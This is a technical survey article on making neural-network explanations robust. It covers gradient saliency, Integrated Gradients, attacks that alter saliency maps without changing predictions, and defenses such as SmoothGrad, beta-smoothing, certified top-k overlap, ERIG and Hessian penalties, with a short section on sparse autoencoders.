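# Smoothing, robust attribution training and adversarial training as defenses for explanations, from saliency maps to sparse dictionary features

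## What does it mean for an explanation to be robust?

A neural network that classifies images takes in the color values of the pixels and returns a score for each class. It computes these scores through millions of arithmetic operations, and reading through those operations does not show a person why a photograph of a dog scored high for "dog". Researchers therefore compute an explanation separately. The most common kind is an attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the model's output. For images, people usually display the scores as a saliency map, a picture of the same size in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores.

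An explanation is robust if it stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly. Many attributions are not robust. Someone who knows the network can make an invisible change to an image that completely changes the saliency map but not the predicted class. This matters when people act on the map, for example when a pathologist uses the highlighted region to decide where to take a biopsy.

Four families of defense address the problem. Smoothing methods average the explanation over many nearby inputs. A second family trains the network to have low curvature, so that its gradients change slowly as the input moves. A third adds a penalty for changes in the explanation to the training objective. The fourth, adversarial training, was developed to protect predictions but also makes explanations more stable. It trains the network on inputs perturbed to raise its loss as much as possible within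 a set bound. A newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes a language model's internal activations in terms of learned features instead of scoring the model's inputs, and it has its own stability problems.

### Gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the class score is S(x) = w·x + b and the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

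w = ∂S/∂x, taken at x₀

The saliency map is the absolute value of w at each pixel. For a color image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the three color channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. A high value marks a pixel where a small change moves the class score a lot.

The gradient with respect to an input can be zero even when that input affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat from x = 1 onward. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, even though only x could have raised the output.

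Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from one to the other and multiplies by the distance traveled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which equals the change in the output. IG scores always sum to this change, F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

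There are dozens of other attribution methods, and they often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. This disagreement is a separate problem from robustness, which concerns one method applied to two nearly identical inputs.

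### The same label with a different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, were the first to attack explanations in this way. They call the interpretation of a network fragile if, for a given image x, someone can construct a second image that looks the same to a person and gets the same label but a substantially different interpretation. To find the second image, the attacker searches for the perturbation d that makes the attribution at x + d differ as much as possible from the attribution at x, while changing no pixel by more than ε and keeping the predicted class the same.

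The attack takes 300 small steps toward this goal. At each step, it computes how to change the pixels to make the two maps less similar, changes them slightly in that direction, and clips the result to stay within the bound. At the end, it keeps the image from the step that changed the map most without changing the label. One version lowers the scores of the pixels that initially ranked highest, while another shifts the map's center of mass as far as it can. A targeted version moves the scores into a region the attacker chose beforehand.

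Ghorbani and colleagues ran the first two versions on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, using a small pretrained network named SqueezeNet. Both attacks disturbed the maps far more than random noise did, and neither changed the label or moved the network's confidence by much. But the maps were unstable even without an attack. When every pixel's value was raised or lowered by 8 units at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for each of the three attribution methods. IG was the hardest of the three to attack, though it was still vulnerable. In one targeted example, the network still classified a picture as a trailer truck while the saliency map shifted to a cloud above the truck.

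Two years later, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can choose the entire map. They minimized the sum of two distances, one between the current map and a target map, and the other between the new output and the old one. They gave a picture of a dog the explanation for a picture of a cat, and in another case produced a map that spelled out a sentence. They repeated the procedure on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. No classification changed, and the median change in the vector of outputs was about 0.001. This result is stronger than the first one because a viewer might notice a noisy map but would have no reason to suspect one that highlights a sensible-looking object.

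### Measuring how far an attribution moves

Researchers need a number for the difference between two maps, and four are in common use.

- Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring features that appear in the top k of both maps. It ignores everything below the cutoff, and it depends on the choice of k.
- Spearman's rank correlation replaces the scores in each map with their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.
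- Kendall's rank correlation looks at every pair of features and checks whether the two maps put the pair in the same order. For maps a and b over n features, τ = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ sign(aᵢ − aⱼ) · sign(bᵢ − bⱼ), where the sum runs over all pairs i < j. It is 1 when all pairs agree and −1 when the order is fully reversed.
- Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two maps, treated as vectors: a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It takes account of the scores themselves and ignores their overall scale.

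These measures can give very different impressions of the same attack. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) switched from Spearman's to Kendall's correlation because Spearman's was often high for pairs of maps that looked different to the eye. In one example, an attack on a flower photograph left a top-1,000 overlap of 0.1% but a Kendall correlation of 0.26. The measures also rank ordinarily trained networks differently. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, the attacked maps kept an average of 47% of their top 100 pixels but had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.18. On the flower photographs, they kept 8% of their top 1,000 pixels and had a correlation of 0.50. The digit network therefore appears more robust by top-k overlap but less robust by Kendall correlation. A claim that a defense "doubles robustness" means little without the measure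 and, for top-k, the value of k.

Training a network to keep Kendall's correlation high is difficult because the measure depends only on the order of the scores and so has no useful gradient. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, proved that, under certain assumptions about how the scores vary, a higher cosine similarity goes with a higher expected Kendall correlation. They also showed three attacked maps that had the same summed absolute difference from the original but very different Kendall correlations with it.

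The choice of inputs to compare matters as much as the choice of measure. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual tests treat two inputs as similar whenever their pixels are close, even if the network responds to them differently. In one of their experiments, the network misclassified about half the copies of an image with added uniform noise of up to 0.05, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06. When the network's answer changes, its explanation should change too, so a test that counts this against the attribution method is measuring a weakness of the network. Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing only nearby inputs that also have nearly equal scores for the predicted class. Attacks that hold the label fixed partly meet this condition, and the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues mostly meets it by holding all the outputs nearly fixed.

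### Why curvature matters

For gradient saliency, a short calculation shows where the instability comes from. Let f be the class score and d a small change to the input x. A Taylor expansion of the gradient gives

∇f(x + d) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hd

where H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to pairs of inputs. The change in the map is thus at most about ‖H‖·‖d‖, where ‖H‖, the norm of the Hessian, measures curvature. The same expansion for the output is

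f(x + d) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·d + ½ dᵀHd

An attacker wants to change the gradient explanation a lot while barely changing the model's output. This is possible whenever the gradient turns quickly along some direction d that is nearly perpendicular to it. A linear model has no such direction, because its Hessian is zero and its gradient is the same everywhere.

Explanations are less robust when the input has more dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues analyzed the simplest nonlinear case, f(x) = q(w·x), where q is a smooth curve. When an attacker shifts the input by d, the relative change in each pixel's score is (w·d)·q″/q′. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, w·d equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 with entries of equal size, that sum is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for a 32 by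 32 image with three color channels and about 388 for a 224 by 224 one. The attacks were weaker on small images than on large ones in experiments, although the networks also differed.

In this simple model, however, a perturbation changes every pixel's attribution by the same relative amount, so the whole map becomes brighter or dimmer but the ranking of the pixels stays the same. The perturbation that rescales the map most also changes the output most. To reorder the pixels without changing its output, a network needs at least two units that respond to different inputs.

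Some attribution methods for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use attention weights, which set how much each position in a layer draws on the others. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that the stability of these attributions depends on how concentrated the attention is allowed to become, and that lowering curvature often does not help.

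### A worked example

A network can compute f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) with a single ReLU, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the point (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because only the larger input affects the output. If each input changes by 0.01, to (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00 but the gradient becomes (0, 1), so all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂. Used as saliency maps, the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0 and an empty top-1 intersection.

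The formula Hd would have predicted no change, because the function is linear on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂ and its Hessian is zero at both points. The gradient changes only at the crease where the two sides meet. Dombrowski and colleagues describe such creases in ReLU networks as points where curvature diverges. To see this, we can round off the crease slightly with the smooth function (1/β)·log(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂)) and β = 1,000. The norm of the Hessian is then about 0.09 at the starting point and 500 at the midpoint of the move. The expansion at the starting point predicts that each entry of the gradient will change by about 0.001, but the true change is almost 1. The exact change is the average of Hd over the path, so the curvature throughout a neighborhood of the input matters. A network can have low curvature at each of its training images and still have creases very close to them.

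IG does no better here. With a baseline of (0, 0), the straight path to (1.00, 0.99) stays on the side where x₁ is larger, so IG gives (1.00, 0), and after the move it gives (0, 1.00). The Shapley value switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increases in the output. It gives (0.505, 0.495) before the move and (0.495, 0.505) after it. These scores also sum to the output, but they barely change, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the two pairs. Yet the order of the two inputs has reversed, so Kendall's correlation is −1, the worst possible value.

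Both gradient maps are correct. At the first point, only nudging x₁ changes the output, and at the second, only nudging x₂ does. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same observation about their own results. They attribute the difference between the two maps to the fragility of the network, since the saliency method measures local sensitivity accurately at both inputs.

### Stability and faithfulness

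Robustness alone is easy to achieve. A method that returns the same uniformly bright map for every image and network is perfectly robust against any attack, but its map carries no information about either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a similar 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues, that a method's output explains nothing about a network if it stays the same when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Chen and colleagues, who set out to make attributions robust, also caution that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct.

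The missing property is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) brought the term into wide use and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the highest-scoring features and measuring how far the output falls.

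Faithfulness and stability can conflict. In the example of the maximum, local sensitivity itself flips, so a faithful account of it must flip too. Any defense that keeps the map stable must either change the function or measure something other than local sensitivity. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for explanations meant to help people obtain a better decision, such as a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. For some continuous functions, no attribution method can both always point toward a helpful change and vary continuously with the input.

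### Dictionary features

Attributions score a model's inputs. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead tried to break down a language model's internal activations, the vectors passed from layer to layer, into parts that people can interpret. Single entries of these vectors are usually hard to interpret. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. An input that contains one feature then also produces a weak, spurious signal for others, called interference.

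A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this by rewriting each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the model's activation vector, z is the code, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each entry of z is a latent. Each latent has its own row in the encoder matrix W_enc and its own direction, which is a column of the decoder matrix W_dec. One SAE in the study has about 131,000 latents for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model that Google released in 2024. Only a small number are active on any given word.

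The function φ keeps the code sparse and is usually ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adds a penalty on the size of the code to push more values to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves larger values unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest values and discards the rest. TopK has the problem of the maximum in its simplest form when k = 1, because a tiny change in the input can reverse the order of two latents at 1.00 and 0.99, setting the first to zero and making the second active. Li and colleagues accordingly compare codes by the overlap between their most active latents, which is top-k intersection applied to latents instead of pixels.

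Researchers check an SAE against its model in two ways. Reconstruction fidelity is how closely ĥ matches h, usually measured by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. Behavioral fidelity is how well the model performs when the reconstruction replaces the original activation and the remaining layers run as before. It is often expressed as the percentage of the model's performance that is retained, with 0% set at the model's loss when zeros replace the activation. This percentage can overstate the SAE's quality. If a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction, and 12.0 with zeros, the SAE recovers 98% of the performance, yet the rise from 2.0 to 2.2 may be as large as the gap between this model and a much smaller one.

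Both measures detect the SAE equivalent of a constant saliency map. An SAE that activates the same latents at the same strength for every input is perfectly stable, but its reconstruction never varies, so its explained variance cannot rise above zero. Neither measure shows whether individual latents match their labels, and an SAE can reconstruct well even if its code changes sharply between two nearly identical sentences.

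## How do SmoothGrad and other smoothing methods stabilize an explanation?

In the example of the maximum, changing each input by 0.01 moved the point across a crease and shifted all the credit from x₁ to x₂. A smoothing method replaces the gradient at the point with an average over a neighborhood that covers both sides of the crease. A small move then changes the explanation only a little, because the old and new neighborhoods mostly overlap. Most smoothing methods don't change the network, so they work on models that are already trained.

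### Averaging over noisy copies

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known smoothing method to make saliency maps look better. Gradient maps of photographs are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate with changes to the image too small to see. To check, they took an image and a copy with so little added noise that the two looked identical, and computed the gradient at points along the line between them. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply, even relative to the largest entry of the gradient.

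SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, computes the gradient of the class score S for each copy, and averages the results:

M(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇S(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The user chooses the noise level σ and the number of samples n. On ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values removed most of the speckle while keeping the shape of the object, and that the maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps only by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, the SmoothGrad maps looked more coherent than plain gradients or IG, and averaging IG maps over noisy copies improved them too. They did not test the maps against attacks or establish whether the speckle was an artifact or a true record of scattered pixels that the network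 uses.

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes two variants of SmoothGrad: NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the input, and FusionGrad, which adds it to both. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies a flaw in SmoothGrad's sampling. A nearly white pixel becomes brighter than white in many of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad averages in gradients from inputs that cannot occur. In one experiment, this out-of-range sampling contributed a noise share of up to 12.6%. AdaptGrad adjusts the sampling so that fewer values fall out of range.

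### Why averaging lowers the curvature

SmoothGrad estimates the exact gradient of a different function. Define the smoothed function as the average of f under the noise:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so ∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)], which is the limit of the SmoothGrad map as n grows. This holds for ReLU networks because they lack a gradient only at the boundaries between their linear pieces, and a random sample almost never lands on one. The SmoothGrad map has this limit only if it averages the signed gradients, with absolute values taken afterwards for display.

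The smoothed function has a finite Hessian everywhere, even where f has a crease. To compute it, write the average as an integral over the noisy points y = x + ε, weighted by the Gaussian density centered at x. When x moves, only the density changes, and its derivative is the density times ε/σ². Therefore

H_σ(x) = (1/σ²) · E[∇f(x + ε) εᵀ]

Suppose the gradient of f never has a norm above L. For any two directions u and v of length 1,

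uᵀH_σ(x)v = (1/σ²) · E[(u·∇f(x + ε)) · (v·ε)] ≤ (L/σ²) · E|v·ε|

The quantity v·ε is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, and its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). The largest value of the left-hand side over all u and v is the norm of the Hessian, so

‖H_σ(x)‖ ≤ (L/σ) · √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 · L/σ

The smoothed map therefore moves by at most 0.80 · L‖d‖/σ when the input moves by d. Doubling σ halves this bound. The constant 0.80 cannot be lowered, because f(x) = L|x₁| reaches the bound at x₁ = 0. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) use the same property in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, but give the curvature only as of order L/σ, without the constant.

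For large images, the limit is informative only for very small perturbations. Two gradients with norms of at most L can't differ by more than 2L, so the limit adds information only if ‖d‖ is below about 2.5σ. With σ at 15% of the pixel range, that is a length of 0.38. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 color image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about a quarter of one brightness step out of 255. In the study by Ghorbani and colleagues, the random perturbation that changed most of the top 1,000 pixels in the explanation was 8 steps. If SmoothGrad withstands perturbations of that size, it must be because of how real networks behave, which only experiments can show.

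### The maximum, smoothed

For f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), each noisy copy has a gradient of (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which input is larger after the noise. The entries of the smoothed gradient are therefore the probabilities that each input is larger. At (1.00, 0.99) with σ = 0.1, the inputs differ by only 0.01, while the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. The first input is larger 52.8% of the time, so the map is about (0.53, 0.47). After the move to (0.99, 1.00), it is about (0.47, 0.53).

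Smoothing raises the cosine similarity between the two maps from 0 to 0.99. The map moves 0.080, within the formula's limit of 0.113 for L = 1. The curvature of the smoothed maximum is at most 5.6, compared with 500 for the lightly rounded version in the previous section. But smoothing only shrinks the difference between near-equal features and doesn't determine which ranks first. The order of the two inputs still reverses, so Kendall's correlation stays at −1 and the top-1 intersection is still empty.

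These numbers assume infinitely many samples. With 50 samples, the estimate of 0.528 has a standard error of 0.07. This is larger than the 0.056 shift caused by the move, so two runs on the same input could easily differ by more than that shift. Reusing the same 50 noise vectors makes the result repeatable, but the average then has 50 small jumps, each a fiftieth the size of the original.

### Beta-smoothing

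The creases come from the ReLUs, so another option is to round them off directly. Dombrowski and colleagues replace every ReLU with the softplus function,

softplus_β(t) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βt))

which is close to ReLU when β is large and bends more gradually when β is small. The softplus network serves only to compute the explanation, and the original network still makes the predictions. (Training the network itself with smooth activations is a separate defense.) A β of about 1 worked well in practice.

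They prove that if an attacker changes the input while holding the output constant, the direction of the gradient changes by at most β · C · D. C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. D is the length of the shortest path between the original and changed inputs along the surface of constant output, which can be much longer than the straight line between them if the surface is strongly curved. A smaller β lowers this limit, just as a larger σ does for SmoothGrad.

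For a network with a single ReLU, the two methods coincide. The gradient of ReLU(w·x) is w when w·x is positive and zero otherwise, so averaging over noise gives w times the probability that the noisy w·x is positive. Suppose the component of the noise along w follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, with density β/(exp(βε/2) + exp(−βε/2))². That probability is then

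1/(1 + exp(−(β/‖w‖) · w·x))

and multiplying it by w gives exactly the gradient of softplus with parameter β/‖w‖. The logistic density is close to a normal one with a standard deviation of about 1.7/β, so beta-smoothing behaves much like SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples. In the example of the maximum, softplus with β = 12 gives (0.53, 0.47), the same map as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1.

The theorem covers only one layer. In a deep network, input noise reaches different units in different amounts and is correlated across them, but softplus smooths each unit separately. For deep networks, Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the two kinds of map look alike.

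### Attacks on the smoothed maps

The manipulation experiments described earlier, in which a dog photograph received the explanation of a cat, used VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers. An attacker needs second derivatives to steer the gradient toward a target map, but a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore optimized the image on a copy of the network that used softplus instead, usually raising the softplus parameter β from 10 to 100 during optimization, and then tested the result on the original ReLU network. This took 1,500 steps for most explanation methods. The attack worked about equally well on three other architectures.

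Dombrowski and colleagues first tested smoothing against an attacker who did not expect it. They took images manipulated to fool the unsmoothed method and recomputed the explanations with decreasing β. The maps moved away from the attacker's target and back toward the explanation of the unmanipulated image. This happened for all six explanation methods, and SmoothGrad had the same effect as σ increased.

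An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, is a harder test. One experiment used 100 targeted attacks directly against each smoothed method, with β = 0.8 for beta-smoothing and 10 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. The attacked maps matched the target less closely than those of the unsmoothed methods by all three measures: mean squared error, Pearson correlation, and structural similarity index. The perturbations needed were at least as visible as those for the unsmoothed methods. The two smoothing methods held up about equally well, but beta-smoothing needs less computation. It takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad takes one of each per noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

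These results show an improvement, but its size is uncertain. The adaptive comparisons appear as scatter plots, with no table of averages. For five of the six explanation methods, the attack on the beta-smoothed version ran for 500 steps or fewer, whereas five of the six original attacks ran for 1,500. Smoother explanations may take fewer steps to attack, but weaker attacks could also account for part of the measured improvement. The attacks on SmoothGrad ran for 1,500 steps. All the attacks tried to reproduce a chosen map, which is harder than scrambling the original, so a map that resists them could still be easy to scramble.

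### Guaranteed overlap of the top pixels

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given size can succeed, whatever the attacker knows, while an experiment can only show that a particular attack failed. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) derived a certificate for top-k intersection by adapting a method that certifies the predictions of noise-averaged classifiers.

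Their argument needs a map whose entries lie between 0 and 1, averaged over Gaussian noise. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the input moves by at most ρ in Euclidean length, an entry with the averaged value z cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − ρ/σ). A competing entry can rise by the corresponding amount. The first therefore stays ahead of a competitor with value z′ as long as

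Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ z′

For example, with σ = 0.12 and ρ = 0.03, a pixel with an averaged score of 0.90 stays ranked above every pixel that scores 0.78 or less.

This condition gives a guarantee about the top K pixels when applied to the pixels at ranks i and 2K − i. If it holds for that pair, at least i of the original top K stay in the top K. If the first i pixels all stay, the claim holds. If one of them drops out, every pixel originally ranked 2K − i or lower is out too, because it cannot overtake the one that dropped. Only the K − i − 1 pixels originally ranked between K and 2K − i can then enter the top K, so more than i of the original pixels remain.

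Ordinary SmoothGrad gets no useful certificate from this theorem. With 50 samples on a 224 by 224 color image, the possible sampling error is so large that two entries would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1 for a certificate. Raising the number of samples to 8,192 cuts the error on each entry from 0.395 to 0.031, but the bounds were still poor. Levine and colleagues therefore changed what they average. In Sparsified SmoothGrad, each pixel gets a 1 in a noisy copy if its gradient is among the largest, say the top 10%, and a 0 otherwise. Its final score is the share of copies in which it got a 1. This gave useful bounds on ImageNet. A gentler version that only capped the top 1% of values and zeroed the small ones did almost as well, which suggests that a few extreme gradients had been compressing the other scores into a narrow range.

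The guarantee is narrow. It holds with a set probability, such as 95%, because the map is estimated from samples. It ensures only that a certain number of the top K pixels in the computed map are also in the top K of the ideal, infinitely sampled map at any input within ρ. It applies only to the sparsified map, and it doesn't establish whether a smoothed map still describes the original model. The radius is also tiny. The published ImageNet bounds use ρ = 0.03 with pixel values between 0 and 1, which allows an attacker to change 58 of the 150,528 color values by one brightness step each, while the attacks on unsmoothed maps change nearly all of them.

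Levine and colleagues also describe an earlier certificate by Lee and colleagues (2019), which uses no noise. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, so its gradient map stays identical until the input reaches the region's boundary. The method computes the distance to the nearest boundary. This guarantee is stronger than partial overlap, but it applies only to plain gradients of piecewise linear networks and takes more computation.

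### Guaranteed predictions from part of the image

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, define stability differently. Their explanation marks each feature as important or not, for example by selecting the quarter of an image's patches with the highest attribution scores. They hide the other patches and check that the classifier still gives the same answer. The explanation is stable if adding back any of the hidden features cannot change the prediction. In their example of an unstable explanation, a classifier answers "goldfish" when given either the whole photograph or only the selected patches, but adding one more patch to the selection changes the answer to "axolotl".

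Checking this directly is impossible for realistic inputs, because an explanation that selects k of n features leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations of the remaining features to test. Xue and colleagues therefore use two weaker properties. An explanation is incrementally stable with radius r if adding up to r features to the selected ones leaves the prediction unchanged. It is decrementally stable with radius r if removing up to r unselected features from the complete input leaves the prediction unchanged.

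They obtain both by smoothing the classifier with random deletions. Multiplicative smoothing makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature with probability λ and otherwise sets it to zero, and averages the classifier's outputs. Any one feature is present in only a fraction λ of the copies, so revealing or hiding it changes each averaged class probability by at most λ. The leading class can lose λ per feature and the runner-up can gain λ, which gives

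r = (p₁ − p₂)/(2λ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities. For the incremental radius, they come from the selected features alone, and for the decremental radius, from the full input. Gaussian noise would not work here, since adding noise to the mask lets some information about the hidden features through.

Because p₁ − p₂ cannot exceed 1, the radius is at most 1/(2λ). If each copy keeps a quarter of the image patches, the guarantee covers at most two added patches, and extending it to eight would require keeping only one patch in sixteen. Xue and colleagues report that useful radii reduce accuracy only slightly on image and language models. However, the guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, so that classifier must replace the original model for predictions. The guarantee also does not cover whether the list of selected features would change after a small change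 in pixel values, which is the failure that Levine and colleagues certify against.

### Smoothing the weights along the path

IG already averages gradients along a path, but its maps remain unstable. Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), the method of Myana and colleagues, keeps the path and changes how each step divides the credit. Let gᵢ be the gradient for feature i at a point on the path. Each step changes the model's output by some amount δf, and feature i receives the share

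wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

of that change. Its total attribution is the sum of wᵢ · δf over all steps. The shares add up to 1 at every step, so the attributions still sum to the total change in the output. Of all the ways to divide the credit that keep the weighted average of gᵢ² above a given threshold, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads the credit as evenly as the threshold permits. The temperature τ sets how evenly. A low temperature gives nearly everything to the features with the largest gradients, and a very high one gives every feature the same share.

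For the maximum, with a baseline of (0, 0) and τ = 3, the move changes ERIG's attributions from (0.58, 0.42) to (0.42, 0.58), while IG's change from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00). Before the move, ERIG gives the second input 0.42 even though its gradient is zero along the whole path.

The analysis splits the change in the map under a small perturbation η into two terms. The first, the model response, arises because the output changes by different amounts along the new path. The second, the weight variation, arises because the gradients change and so do the shares. If L_f limits the slope of f, L_g limits its curvature, and P is the length of the path, then to first order

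change ≤ (L_f + ½ L_g P) · ‖η‖ + (L_f² L_g P/(2τ)) · ‖η‖

Only the limit on the second term depends on the temperature τ, and it shrinks as τ rises. This explains the direction of the effect but does not certify any particular map, because nobody can compute L_f and L_g exactly for a deep network. For ReLU networks, L_g does not exist, and Myana and colleagues instead apply the theorem to the Gaussian-smoothed network f_σ, whose gradient SmoothGrad estimates.

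In tests with temperatures (τ) from 0.001 to 1,000, the maps were unstable below τ = 3, then improved sharply and leveled off. Noise in the maps kept falling as τ rose. Scores for fidelity and for locating the object peaked near τ = 3, because at high temperatures the method no longer distinguishes important features from unimportant ones.

Myana and colleagues compared ERIG with SmoothGrad and four path methods on six ImageNet classifiers, and on five more with photographs of pets. They report that ERIG was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method. That average includes two measures of the absolute change in the scores, which favor methods that produce small scores. The third measure, relative input stability, divides the percentage change in the map by the percentage change in the input and takes the largest value over 50 random perturbations, so lower values are better.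 The table gives the ImageNet results for this measure. Blur IG, which follows a path of progressively less blurred copies of the image, was the best of the methods other than ERIG on all six networks.

| Network | IG | SmoothGrad | Blur IG | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 102.3 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 24.1 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
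| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 9.6 | 0.8 |

By this measure, ERIG was more stable than the next-best method by a factor of 1.4 to 13, but on one of the pet classifiers it was the least stable of the six methods. SmoothGrad, with the recommended 50 samples, was less stable than IG on two of the ImageNet networks. Sampling error may be part of the reason, since redrawing SmoothGrad's random noise changes the map even when the input stays the same.

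Myana and colleagues also attacked IG, ERIG and a variant of IG with squared gradients as weights, differentiating through each method to find perturbations that changed its map but not the label. ERIG was the most stable on all six ImageNet networks. On two of them, though, the attack changed ERIG's map no more than random noise had, relative to the change in the input, so it probably did not find the worst case.

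A high temperature can also produce stability by flattening the map. If all features receive nearly equal shares, the map barely changes under any perturbation, much like the constant map in the previous section. ERIG was about level with the best competitor on the fidelity tests, and SmoothGrad usually came last, but these tests cannot rule out flattening. They depend only on the ranking of the pixels, which stays the same even when the differences between scores are minute. Each ERIG step takes only about 25% longer than an IG step and needs no noisy copies.

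## Can a network be trained to have low curvature?

SmoothGrad and beta-smoothing leave the network unchanged and explain a smoothed copy of it. The alternative is to train the network so that its gradient changes slowly as the input moves. A plain gradient map is then stable without averaging, and it describes the same function that makes the predictions. This approach has to be applied during training, so it doesn't help with a model that is already in use.

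### Penalizing the Hessian

The direct method adds curvature to the training objective. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, minimize

loss + ζ · Σ ‖H(x)‖_F²

where the sum runs over the training inputs and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. The Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian. A limit on this norm at every input also limits how far the gradient map can move. Unlike the 2019 theorem on beta-smoothing, this holds even when the attacker lets the output change.

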